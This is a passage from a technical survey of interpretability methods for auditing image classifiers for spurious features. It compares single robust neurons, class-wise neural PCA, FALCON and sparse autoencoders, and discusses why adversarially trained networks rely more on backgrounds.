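Where robust training does reduce superposition, no study has shown that this makes the neurons of a full-size network easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis list the recognisable neurons that Engstrom and colleagues reported among the facts that superposition could explain, but they did not examine any neurons. Bereska and colleagues leave the question open because their measure counts features without assessing whether people can recognise them. They suggest that robust training may replace uninterpretable shortcuts with richer features, in which case neurons could become easier to interpret even as the number of features grew. In August 2026, Elimadi still listed the link to interpretability as a question for future work.

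Researchers could use the networks from Gorton and Lewis to test whether superposition makes neurons respond to several concepts, because these networks differ in robustness and already have estimates of superposition. For each neuron in a network's last hidden layer, they could show people the images from several classes that activate it most strongly, then count how many neurons respond to unrelated things. If superposition is the cause, that count should fall as the reconstruction error falls.

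Robust training may be only weakly related to whether a neuron responds to one concept or several. It is supposed to discard non-robust features, which people mostly cannot see. This frees capacity that the network might use to give animals and vehicles separate neurons. But animals and vehicles are both visible and hard to erase with a small change to the image, so the training objective does not directly reward separating them.

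Neurons can also respond to several concepts when a layer has enough neurons for each concept to have its own. In the earlier example of a rotated layer, both neurons responded to stripes and to water, although one neuron could have responded to each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise in training even when there are at least as many neurons as features. It warns that finding polysemantic neurons is not enough to show that superposition caused them.

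A network can have fewer features per neuron even as its neurons become more polysemantic. Earlier work found that dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, makes neurons more polysemantic because the network spreads each feature over several neurons in case one of them is off. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout also reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to half. They suggest that the redundant copies take up capacity, which leaves room for fewer features.

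An auditor who finds a neuron that responds to several concepts in a robust network cannot tell from that neuron alone how to fix it. A wider layer might help if the layer represents more features than it has neurons, but not if the features' directions just don't line up with individual neurons.

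## Single neurons compared with combinations of neurons

If the concepts in a layer don't line up with its neurons, an auditor can look along other directions in the last hidden layer of the same robust network. Neuhaus and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method called class-wise neural PCA. Like Singla and Feizi, they wanted to find spurious features in ImageNet. They dropped only the assumption that the unit to examine is a single neuron. The method still needs an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to produce clear pictures, and people still have to recognise what the pictures show.

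### How class-wise neural PCA works

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of data points varies most. Neuhaus and colleagues apply it to one class at a time:

1. Multiply each neuron's activation by its output weight for class $k$. This gives a list of 2,048 contributions, $c(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$, which add up to the logit apart from the bias.
2. Average these lists over the training images of the class, and subtract the average $\bar c$ from each list.
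3. Compute the covariance matrix of the centred lists, which records how strongly the contributions of each pair of neurons rise and fall together within the class.
4. Take the eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of this matrix. They have length 1, are perpendicular to each other, and come in order of how much the images vary along them.

Component $l$ then contributes

$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\; v_l^\top\big(c(x)-\bar c\big)$$

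to the logit, which becomes

$$z_k(x) = \sum_j \bar c_j + b_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

The first two terms are the same for every image. The last sum shows how much each component moves an image's score above or below the class average. In the formula for $\alpha_l$, the first factor measures how much a step along the component changes the logit, and the second measures how far the image lies from the class average in that direction. If the positive and negative entries of an eigenvector cancel out, images can vary a lot along it without changing the score.

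Here is an example with invented numbers, for the class "hummingbird" and three neurons. Suppose 15% of the photographs show a bird feeder:

| Contribution to the logit | Beak neuron | Red neuron | Glass neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image without a feeder | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| image with a feeder | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| class average | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

An image with a feeder differs from the average by (0, 1.7, 1.7), and one without by (0, −0.3, −0.3). All the variation lies along one line, so the first eigenvector is (0, 0.71, 0.71). This component adds 3.4 to the score of an image with a feeder and subtracts 0.6 from the score of an image without one. The beak neuron has zero weight in this component because its contribution is the same in every image.

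The importance score in *Salient ImageNet* would rank the beak neuron first and the other two far behind. If five neurons for feathers and wings each contributed more than 0.5 on average, the feeder would not show up in the top five at all. Neural PCA subtracts these averages in the second step. (Singla and Feizi average over a slightly different set of images, but Neuhaus and colleagues report that this does not change the top five neurons.)

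To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a uniformly grey image $g$ and change it to raise the component's contribution:

$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-g\|_2 \le 30} \alpha_l(x')$$

The limit here is 30, compared with 500 for the feature attacks in the neuron audits, which they think overactivate the neurons. Starting from a grey image also makes the result more informative, because a feeder that appears in it must come from the network, whereas a feature attack on a photograph of a bird at a feeder may only strengthen the feeder already there.

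Neuhaus and colleagues looked for harmful spurious features, which they define as features that can trigger a class prediction even when the object is absent. For each class, they visualised the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to that class. A labeller then looked at each component's picture, its five top training images and their heat maps. They marked the component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps fell mostly outside the object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet.

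### Hummingbirds and bird feeders

In their own robust network, Neuhaus and colleagues found that the second component for hummingbirds responds to bird feeders. They found a feeder in 15% of the training images and part of one in another 15%. The third component responds to these partial feeders. Singla and Feizi's method had reported no spurious feature for this class.

The two audits used different robust networks, so Neuhaus and colleagues also ran neural PCA on the robust ResNet-50 from the neuron audits. The top five neurons for hummingbirds respond to similar photographs and do not detect the feeder, while the top five components respond to different groups of photographs, including photographs with feeders.

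They then extended the comparison to all 1,000 classes, using the same network. For each class, they took the five training images that most activate each of the top five neurons and each of the top five components. The images differed more between components than between neurons on all three automatic measures of visual similarity.

Several neurons often share the same top images. For the class "badger", three of the five neurons have the same five top images. If each image shared by a pair of neurons counts as one match, "badger" has 28 matches out of a possible 50. With neural PCA, the class with the most matches is "lumbermill", which has 10.

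The class "groom" has 24 such matches between neurons, and it also gives reason to doubt the labels in *Salient ImageNet*. Four of its neurons have very similar photographs and heat maps, but workers voted to label three of them spurious and one core. Three of these votes were 3 to 2 and the other was 4 to 1. Neural PCA gives separate components for the bride, ceilings with lights, and trees, so an auditor sees three possible cues instead of the same one several times.

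PCA guarantees some of this diversity because the scores of any two components are uncorrelated across the training images of a class, so they cannot rank the images in the same way. The comparison therefore shows that five components cover more of a class than five neurons do, which matters to an auditor with limited time, but it does not show that each component matches a human concept better than a neuron does.

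The hummingbird component also responds to red flowers. Its picture includes some of their features, and when Neuhaus and colleagues sorted nine million photographs from another collection by the component's score, many near the top showed red flowers. They point out that parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate flowers. The component may respond to something that feeders and flowers have in common, or to two concepts that PCA has not separated.

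### Is the neuron at fault, or the ranking?

According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the neuron method misses features partly because 1,000 classes share a layer of 2,048 neurons. Some neurons therefore end up as core for one class and spurious for another, even though the images look quite different. Neural PCA avoids this by computing new components for every class, so a component only has to make sense within one class.

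The other reason is that Singla and Feizi choose neurons by their average influence, which ignores how images vary within a class. This is a problem with the ranking, so an auditor could still use single neurons but rank them by how much their contribution varies within the class, and skip any neuron that closely follows one already on the list. Neuhaus and colleagues compare their components only with neurons ranked by average contribution, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from combining neurons and how much from looking at variation.

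The eigenvectors could help to show whether a single neuron can detect feeders or a combination is needed. The squared entries of an eigenvector add up to 1, so each one gives a neuron's share of the component. If one neuron's share of the feeder component were 0.9, the network would have something close to a feeder neuron, and the audit would have missed it only because of its low average. If the largest share were 0.05, no single neuron would be enough to detect feeders.

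Neural PCA depends on the neuron axes when it divides up the logit, because it first multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's weight. Rotating the layer beforehand would generally produce different components, even though the logits would stay the same. Ordinary PCA on the unweighted activations would find the same directions after a rotation. Neural PCA therefore doesn't show that any set of axes would work equally well.

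### Counting spurious features

At first sight, the neuron method seems to find more. But the two totals come from audits that differ in almost every respect:

| | Single neurons | Neural PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training of the ResNet-50 | against small $\ell_2$ changes | against small changes measured in several norms |
| Inspected per class | 5 neurons | 10 components |
| Target | any spurious feature | harmful spurious features |
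| Main evidence | heat maps | picture made from grey, photographs and heat maps |
| Decision | majority of five workers | one labeller, confirmed by a second |
| Judged spurious | 630 of 5,000 | 322 of 10,000 |
| Classes affected | 357 | 230 |

Neural PCA yields fewer spurious features under stricter criteria and more when more units are inspected per class. Neuhaus and colleagues accept that the two methods are hard to compare, but say that neural PCA finds more spurious features than the neuron method when both use the same network and the weaker criteria.

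They also compared the audits on 100 classes they had chosen for a new test dataset, each with a spurious feature found by neural PCA. The neuron method had reported no spurious feature for 46 of these classes, including koala, where neural PCA found eucalyptus leaves, and mountain bike, where it found forest. Even where both methods report a spurious feature, the features may differ.

The 100 classes in this comparison were all chosen from the successes of neural PCA, so the comparison could only reveal features that the neuron method missed. The neuron method flagged 357 classes in total and neural PCA flagged 230, so in at least 127 classes only the neuron method found anything. Some of the features in those classes may not meet the stricter definition of harm, and others may be labelling mistakes like those for "groom". But some could be real cues that neural PCA missed, so an auditor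 who wanted a full list would have reason to use both methods.

### What single neurons still offer

The neuron method is simpler than neural PCA. It takes one average and one multiplication per neuron, and it identifies an existing part of the network that an auditor can set to zero. Neural PCA has to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 neurons from about 1,300 images per class. With 1,300 images, at most 1,299 components can have nonzero variance, and those with little variance partly reflect which photographs were in the training set. Neuhaus and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using only the first 128 components.

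Neurons also don't have to be perpendicular, whereas PCA components do. This matters because the concepts in photographs may overlap. If feeders often appear with red flowers, the best directions for the two might be 40 degrees apart, and PCA could not return both. It might return one component for what they share and another for the difference between them, and the second would be hard to name. The negative end of a component can also mean something different from the positive end. When Neuhaus and colleagues remove a spurious component's influence, they remove only its positive contributions because they consider the negative ones "semantically different".

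Another advantage of single neurons is that they are the same units in every class. An auditor who finds that neuron 595 responds to flowers can look up its weight for all 1,000 classes and see where else flowers might matter. The second component for hummingbirds exists only for that class, so to find out whether the network also associates feeders with bees, an auditor would have to search the components for bees and judge by eye whether one of them shows feeders.

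Neural PCA can also miss cues, because subtracting the class average removes any cue that adds the same amount to every image of a class. If every photograph of a plate contained the same amount of food, a food neuron could have the highest importance for the class but would not appear in any component. Real cues are rarely this constant, but the more reliably a cue accompanies a class, the less variation PCA can detect.

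### Groups of neurons

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) combines neurons without adding them up, by looking for images that strongly activate several at once. Soheil Feizi co-wrote both this paper and the earlier *Salient ImageNet*.

Their program, FALCON, first labels single neurons. It collects the images that activate a neuron strongly, crops them to the active region, and uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to find fitting captions in a collection of 400 million. It keeps the words these captions share. It then finds images that otherwise resemble the first set but barely activate the neuron, and drops any word that fits them too. For one neuron that responds to komondors, a dog breed with a corded coat, this removes "white" and "dog" and leaves "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". Singla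 and Feizi's workers saw no such contrasting images, so they could not rule out a label like "dog" in the same way.

FALCON considers a neuron only if more than ten images activate it above a threshold, which Kalibhat and colleagues set at 16 standard deviations above the layer's mean activation. In the last hidden layers of six ResNet-50s trained without labels, 6% to 26% of neurons met this criterion. In a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way with labels, only 0.68% did, or about 14 of 2,048.

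The threshold measures how extreme a neuron's activations are, not whether people can recognise what causes them, so this result is weaker evidence against the assumption than it first appears. A neuron that responded moderately to all water and to nothing else would fail. *CoSy* (2024), an evaluation of methods for labelling neurons, also notes that FALCON's original settings leave fewer than 50 explainable neurons. Kalibhat and colleagues do show that some neurons that pass the threshold still respond to unrelated things.

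Two of these neurons come from DINO, a network trained without labels. Neuron 763 responds to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and neuron 1927 responds to rockets and morel mushrooms. Images that strongly activate both neurons show only morels, while images that activate neurons 763 and 1007 together show coral patterns. Morels and corals each correspond to a pair of neurons rather than a single neuron, which is what one would expect if features share neurons, as in superposition.

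However, requiring two neurons to be active at once narrows the set of images, and a smaller set will often look more coherent. Kalibhat and colleagues also keep only groups whose images CLIP rates as similar, so the groups they call interpretable were selected for coherence. A fairer test would compare these groups with equally small sets of images chosen by a stricter threshold on one neuron. None of the networks in the study was adversarially trained, so the 0.68% figure is weak evidence about the neurons that auditors use.

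### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders avoid two drawbacks of neural PCA, because their directions don't have to be perpendicular and every class shares the same set. The idea goes back to work by Olshausen and Field in the 1990s. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits that work with establishing that natural signals can be built from a few elements of a large dictionary.

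If $a$ lists how active each element of the dictionary is, the encoding and the reconstruction are

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\phi(x)-\beta)\big) \qquad\qquad \hat\phi(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + \beta$$

In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, and training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries of $a$, $\|\phi(x)-\hat\phi(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$. Each entry is a unit with its own direction in the layer, and we can look at the images that activate it most, as with a neuron. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to individual image patches in vision transformers and treats the units as hypotheses to test.

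Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, scored such units against the original neurons of CLIP's image network. Let $s_{nm}$ be the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate vision model, and let $\tilde a_n$ be the activation for image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit:

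$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}$$

(The paper prints the formula with the number of pairs as the divisor, but a selective unit could then never reach the scores it reports.)

The best original neuron scored 0.01 in every layer tested. The best autoencoder unit scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. In the last layer, about 90% of the autoencoder units scored higher than the original neurons. These autoencoders had no more units than the layer had neurons, so extra units do not explain the improvement.

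Pach and colleagues also showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases overall, and in 93.5% when the two scores were furthest apart. When the scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was only 55.7%.

The gap between 0.01 and 0.86 probably overstates the difference in clarity, because the score also depends on how strongly a unit responds to unrelated images. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show koalas, with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and all other pairs have a similarity of zero. A unit with a rescaled activation of 1 for the koalas and 0 for the rest scores 0.9. If its activation for the rest is 0.5, it scores 0.0003, although its top ten images are the same. CLIP's neurons take both positive and negative values, so an image with a middling activation may well end up near 0.5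 after rescaling. Activations in a ResNet-50's last hidden layer are never negative, so its neurons might score higher even if they were no easier to recognise.

The autoencoder's units also leave out part of what the layer encodes. With at most 20 active units per image, the autoencoder explained 66.8% of the variance in the activations. Allowing only one active unit made the units clearer but reduced the explained variance to 31.3%. An auditor who inspected only the units could miss a cue that they leave out, whereas the 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50 account for the whole logit.

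Some evidence suggests that the units also affect a model's output. Pach and colleagues attached an autoencoder to the image network of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and raised the activation of one unit that responds to pencils. When asked for a love poem, LLaVA began to write about pencils. Lowering the activation of the units for knives and laptops made LLaVA leave those objects out of its descriptions.

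*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a way to score units without concept labels or a separate model to judge similarity. A unit therefore cannot score well only because another network happens to group images in the same way.

These comparisons of units with neurons did not use adversarially trained classifiers. Gorton and Lewis, and Bereska and colleagues, both trained autoencoders on robust networks, but they used them to estimate superposition rather than to test whether people could recognise the units.

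Much of the material for such a test already exists. Gorton and Lewis made their autoencoders eight times as wide as the layer, which gives 16,384 units for the 2,048 feature maps just before the network's final averaging. One of their networks was trained with the auditors' budget of 3. Researchers could average each unit's activation over the image, select units and neurons by the same rule, and ask people to describe both without telling them which was which. Including neural PCA components selected by that rule would also show whether the feeder went unnoticed because the auditors examined single neurons or because of how they ranked them.

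## What a robust model's neurons reveal about the data and about other models

Neural PCA found the bird feeder in a robust network that misclassifies more than 40% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so few people would deploy that network. Auditors usually want to know about a more accurate standard model. Auditing such a model with either neural PCA or the single-neuron methods therefore requires assuming that the concepts found in a robust network also matter to the audited model.

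### Two ways to read a robust neuron

An auditor can use a robust neuron to measure photographs. For example, the activation of neuron 1456 can serve as an estimate of how much of a buckle each purse image shows. This works even if no other network has a buckle neuron, because it requires only that the activation rise with the amount of buckle visible. Singla and colleagues allow for this reading when they call robust neurons attributes of the data. To learn anything about another network, the auditor still has to run that network on the images sorted by the neuron's activation.

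The neuron can also be evidence of what another network uses. Both networks trained on the same photographs of purses, so if buckles helped one recognise purses, they probably helped the other. This inference is riskier, because two networks can learn different cues from the same photographs, and adversarial training is meant to change which cues a network learns.

Barlow's results give some idea of how well the neurons fit another network. Singla and colleagues built their decision trees for the errors of a standard ResNet-50 and for those of the robust network itself, using the robust neurons both times. The table shows the share of classes in which the most important leaf met their criteria, including an error rate more than 10 points above the class average:

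| Images grouped by | Levels in the tree | Errors of the standard network | Errors of the robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| label | 1 | 59.6% | 97.7% |
| label | 3 | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| prediction | 1 | 21.1% | 78.7% |
| prediction | 3 | 64.9% | 80.4% |

A single robust neuron describes the robust network's own errors much more often than the standard network's. Part of this difference arises because the criteria are easier to meet when a network makes more errors, as the robust network does. If a network gets 5% of a class wrong, a leaf needs a 15% error rate to qualify, three times the class rate, but if it gets 40% wrong, the leaf needs 50%, only a quarter more. Still, the neurons describe many of the standard network's errors, which would be surprising if the two networks had little in common.

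### Accuracy gaps in 89 models

*Spuriosity Rankings* tests on a much larger scale whether other models depend on the cues that robust neurons detect. For each of the 357 classes with a spurious neuron, it takes the 50 validation images and compares accuracy on the ten with the highest spuriosity and the ten with the lowest. The 89 models tested include convolutional networks, vision transformers and versions of CLIP, some trained without labels and some trained adversarially.

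Every model was less accurate on the images without the spurious cues, by 10 to 30%. Sampling error is too small to explain this. With ten images at each end and an accuracy of around 70%, it would produce a typical gap of about 20 points in either direction for a single class, but only about one point when averaged over 357 classes.

The paper also compares the gaps class by class. If one model has a large gap for otters, which usually appear near water, other models tend to have one too. The average correlation between two models' gaps was 0.69, and the variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large across classes as across models. The paper concludes that the training data affect a model's biases far more than the training method does, which would justify using one robust network to find cues for all the others.

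These two figures are weaker evidence than the average gap, because every model was tested on the same 20 images per class. Suppose the ten otters without water also happen to be small and half hidden. Most models will then do badly on those images, and the models' gaps will agree even if no model uses water. This shared difficulty raises both the correlation between models and the variance across classes. Splitting each class at random into two groups of ten and correlating the resulting gaps would measure its effect. Even without correcting for this effect, a correlation of 0.69 means that one model's gaps account for only about half of the variance in another's.

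A second comparison in the paper tested how models use the marked regions. For all 5,000 class-neuron pairs, the region was stripped of colour, blurred, or cut into patches that were then rotated, changes that mainly affect colour, texture and shape, respectively. The resulting accuracy losses in a standard ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer correlated at 0.724. The two models differed most on rotated patches, which often barely affected the transformer. Here too, some agreement would arise even if the models shared no cues, because damage to a large region hurts most models more than damage to a small one.

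Retraining the models gives better evidence. The paper retrained only the output heads of five models of different kinds, using the 100 images per class with the least spurious content. This brought the average gap below 5% and lowered validation accuracy by 1 to 3%. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. A ranking from one robust network can therefore identify images that change how quite different models behave.

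In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the spurious cue was present. For "car wheel", average accuracy was 54.2% lower on images showing most of a car's body. The models presumably answered with a kind of car, which is often a fair description of the picture. The top images in such classes often show another ImageNet object, such as a monitor or a spider, more prominently than the labelled one. The neurons can therefore help people find doubtful labels in the data before anyone audits a model.

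### Photographs with the cue but without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues used real photographs to test whether a spurious feature alone can make a model predict a class. Lower accuracy on otters without water doesn't show that water alone would make a model predict "otter". They ranked the photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by each spurious component and looked for ones that lacked the class object but that the robust network and three standard ones all assigned to the class.

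The top 625 images that the robust network assigned to each class included 77 such images for hummingbird and 179 for freight car. Standard networks classified red flowers and bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still classified these images as hummingbirds even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

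This is the most direct evidence that cues found in a robust network also affect standard ones. The photographs contain no added noise or masks, and the object is absent, so the networks must be responding to something else in the picture. We can't tell from these images how often the cue has this effect, because Neuhaus and colleagues selected ones that fooled all four networks.

They built a test set called Spurious ImageNet in a similar way. It has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Two people had to agree that each photograph contained the spurious cue but not the object, and at least two of the same four networks had to predict the class. To score a model on class $k$, they compare the probability $p_k$ that it gives the class for a real test image $x$ of the class and for a cue-only photograph $s$:

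$$\text{AUC}_k = P\big(p_k(x) > p_k(s)\big)$$

A model that always gives real koalas a higher koala probability than eucalyptus leaves scores 1. One that cannot tell them apart by this probability scores 0.5. The final score is the average over the 100 classes:

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| robust ResNet-50 of Neuhaus and colleagues | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
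| robust ResNet-50 from the neuron audits | ImageNet-1k | 57.9% | 0.651 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5, a vision transformer | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 86.0% | 0.917 |

(ImageNet-1k is the usual set with 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k is a larger one with about 21,000.)

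Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features are mainly a problem of the training set rather than the classifier. The effect of training on ImageNet-21k supports this conclusion. It has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training on it penalizes a network for confusing them with hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. This extra training raised ConvNeXt-L's score by 0.107 with no change in architecture. But the training method clearly matters too, since models trained only on ImageNet-1k also differ a lot from each other. Standard ones score from 0.75 to 0.88, and the two robust ones score far lower.

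Two features of the test exaggerate how unusual they are. One is the selection of images, which puts one robust network at a disadvantage because that network was used to rank the photographs and was one of the four used to decide which to include. However, the robust ResNet-50 from the neuron audits was not used in the selection and scored almost as low.

The other is accuracy. A network that often fails to recognise real koalas will give many of them a low probability, so eucalyptus leaves can score higher than those koalas even if the cue has no effect. As a rough model, suppose a network ranks every test image it classifies correctly above all the cue-only photographs, and ranks misclassified images above them half of the time. A network with 57.9% accuracy would score 0.79 and one with 81.2% would score 0.91. A standard ResNet-50 with 81.2% accuracy scored 0.851, which is 0.200 above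 the robust one from the audits. By this estimate, accuracy could explain somewhat more than half of the difference.

### Removing the same cue from another network

Neuhaus and colleagues also looked for the robust network's spurious components inside other networks. Their method, SpuFix, starts with the training images of one class. For each image $x_s$, it takes the component's contribution $\alpha(x_s)$ in the robust network, along with the other network's list of neuron contributions $\tilde c(x_s)$. It then finds the direction in the other network that varies most closely with the component:

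$$b \;\propto\; \sum_s \big(\tilde c(x_s) - \bar c\,\big)\,\alpha(x_s)$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of the other network's lists over the class. If images with a feeder tend to raise certain neurons in the other network, those neurons get a large weight in $b$. SpuFix then subtracts whatever this direction adds to the class's score above the average, without retraining the network.

This raised the two robust networks' Spurious ImageNet scores from 0.630 to 0.763 and from 0.651 to 0.764. The gains in standard networks were much smaller. ConvNeXt-L went from 0.803 to 0.819, ViT-B from 0.850 to 0.859, and VOLO-D5 from 0.882 to 0.907, all with no loss of accuracy.

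So standard networks encode something that varies with the robust network's cues, and removing it makes them slightly less dependent on those cues. The gains may be small because the standard networks had less room to improve, because the matched direction captures only part of how they represent a feeder, or because they learned to associate hummingbirds with a different aspect of the same photographs, such as the red of the feeder rather than its shape. An auditor can therefore use the robust component to locate a problem in another network, but the component may not describe that problem completely.

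### Robust networks rely more on backgrounds

Other evidence that robust networks are unusual comes from tests with no role for robust neurons. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, introduced RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs sorted into ten broad classes, in which people had outlined each object by hand. They added noise to either the object or the background and recorded the accuracies $a_{\text{fg}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$. With $\bar a$ for the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is:

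$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise scores 0.33. A higher score means the network depends more on the object. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of all the groups tested, well below standard ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when backgrounds were plain grey.

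Lower overall accuracy is an unlikely explanation. Every network received a new output head for the ten classes and classified more than 90% of the unaltered test images correctly.

In the same study, neuron 1448 of a robust ResNet-50 responds to the floppy ears of dogs. On test images that weren't used to choose the neuron, its heat maps overlapped with hand-drawn outlines of the ears by about 50% on average. This was the best match among 2,048 candidates, so it isn't typical, but it shows that robust networks can have clear detectors for parts of objects and still depend more on backgrounds than standard networks do.

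Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found a smaller effect in the same direction using their masks for all of ImageNet. On a similar scale, dependence on core regions was 0.44 for standard ResNets and 0.38 for adversarially trained ones. *Spuriosity Rankings* reports a consistent result using natural images instead of noise. It fits a line that predicts each model's accuracy on images without the spurious cues from its accuracy on images with them, and adversarially trained ResNets fell furthest below this line.

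The two methods agree about robust ResNets but disagree about CLIP. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi gave the lowest score to zero-shot CLIP transformers, which classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, zero-shot CLIP models were furthest above the line. The paper's introduction describes CLIP as the most biased and robust models as the least, but its results show the reverse. Noise may be an unfair test for CLIP, since networks differ in how well they tolerate noise of any kind.

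### Why robustness can favour a spurious cue

These findings were unexpected because researchers had often blamed adversarial vulnerability on spurious correlations. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain them with a linear model. The model predicts a number $y$ from features $x$ with weights $\theta$. An attacker may add any change $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$, and the worst squared error is then

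$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\big(y - \theta^\top(x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y-\theta^\top x| + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1$$

Against $\ell_2$ attacks, $p$ and $q$ are both 2, so the damage grows with the ordinary length of the weight vector. Suppose $y$ equals a core feature, and a spurious feature usually has nearly the same value. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the core feature and predicts perfectly, and its weight vector has length 1. Changing the weights to (0.5, 0.5) causes small errors where the two features differ, but it shortens the vector to 0.71, so an attacker can do 29% less damage. If the attacks are strong enough, adversarial training will produce a model that uses both features.

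If a network recognises drakes only by their green heads, an attacker can use the whole perturbation budget on the head, but has to divide it between the head and the water if the network also uses the water.

An $\ell_\infty$ attack instead limits the change to each feature separately, so the attacker can change both features by the full amount. The damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so the spurious feature offers no protection. It helps only if its values are larger. If they were three times as large, weights of 0.5 and 0.17 would give the same output, and the sum would fall to 0.67.

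The theory predicts that $\ell_2$ training should increase dependence on backgrounds more reliably than $\ell_\infty$ training does. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten of each kind:

| Test | $\ell_2$ networks with a larger gap than the standard one | $\ell_\infty$ networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9: background from the same class or a random one | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
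| Waterbirds: usual or unusual background for the bird | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On ImageNet-9, the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when backgrounds were randomized, while the ResNet-50 trained against the largest $\ell_2$ changes lost 18.9%. The neuron audits use an $\ell_2$-trained network, so it probably also loses more accuracy than a standard network when backgrounds are randomized.

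Robust networks also lost more accuracy than expected on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. They did not lose more than expected on images with added blur or noise, which keep their usual backgrounds. The ObjectNet result is harder to interpret than the tests with swapped backgrounds, because the ObjectNet photographs also show objects from odd angles.

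In a photo of a duck, a large area of water is easy for a person to recognise and survives small changes to the image, but it isn't part of the duck. A neuron in a robust model that detects water can therefore match a human concept and still reflect a greater dependence on backgrounds than a standard network has.

*Spuriosity Rankings* argues that this bias suits an audit, because a network that overuses spurious cues is more likely to reveal them, and the features it overlooks will mainly be core ones. This is reasonable if the auditor wants a list of candidates, but some of them will matter little to the audited network. In two examples from Singla and Feizi, a standard network recognised every clean image of triumphal arches and ostriches. With very strong noise in the spurious regions, it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost no ostriches. The auditor needs to run a test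 like this on the audited network before reporting that it relies on a cue.

### What a robust model may miss

The opposite error, missing a cue that a standard network uses, is harder to detect because a cue that the robust network ignores never gets on the list. The clearest examples are the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which standard networks use and people cannot see. Such cues can still cause failures, although *Spuriosity Rankings* suggests that an audit should overlook them because they have no meaning to people. If one hospital's scanner left a faint pattern in every image, and that hospital treated most of the severe cases, a standard network could learn to use the pattern to predict severe disease. A robust network might ignore the pattern, and an audit based on its neurons would then miss the problem.

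Adversarial training, unlike standard training, also discourages a network from relying on some cues that people can see. An attacker can concentrate the whole change allowed in training, which has size 3, in one part of the image. On a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, this is enough to shift every colour value by about 44 brightness levels out of 255. Such a shift could add or remove a small, pale watermark that a person looking closely would notice.

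Singla and Feizi expect that their method might miss gender and race. These pose a different problem because they have no location of their own in an image. A heat map can highlight a face, but it cannot show whether the neuron responds to the person's gender, skin colour or expression. Overall brightness and sharpness pose the same problem.

*Spuriosity Rankings* partly overcomes this by also looking at the images that activate a neuron least. In a hair-colour classifier trained on CelebA, it found neurons whose heat maps covered faces instead of hair. The people in a neuron's top images all seemed to be of one race, and those in its bottom images of another. The paper infers that a model could associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on brown-skinned people with blond hair. The comparison suggests what the neuron responds to, although lighting or image quality might also differ between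 the two groups.

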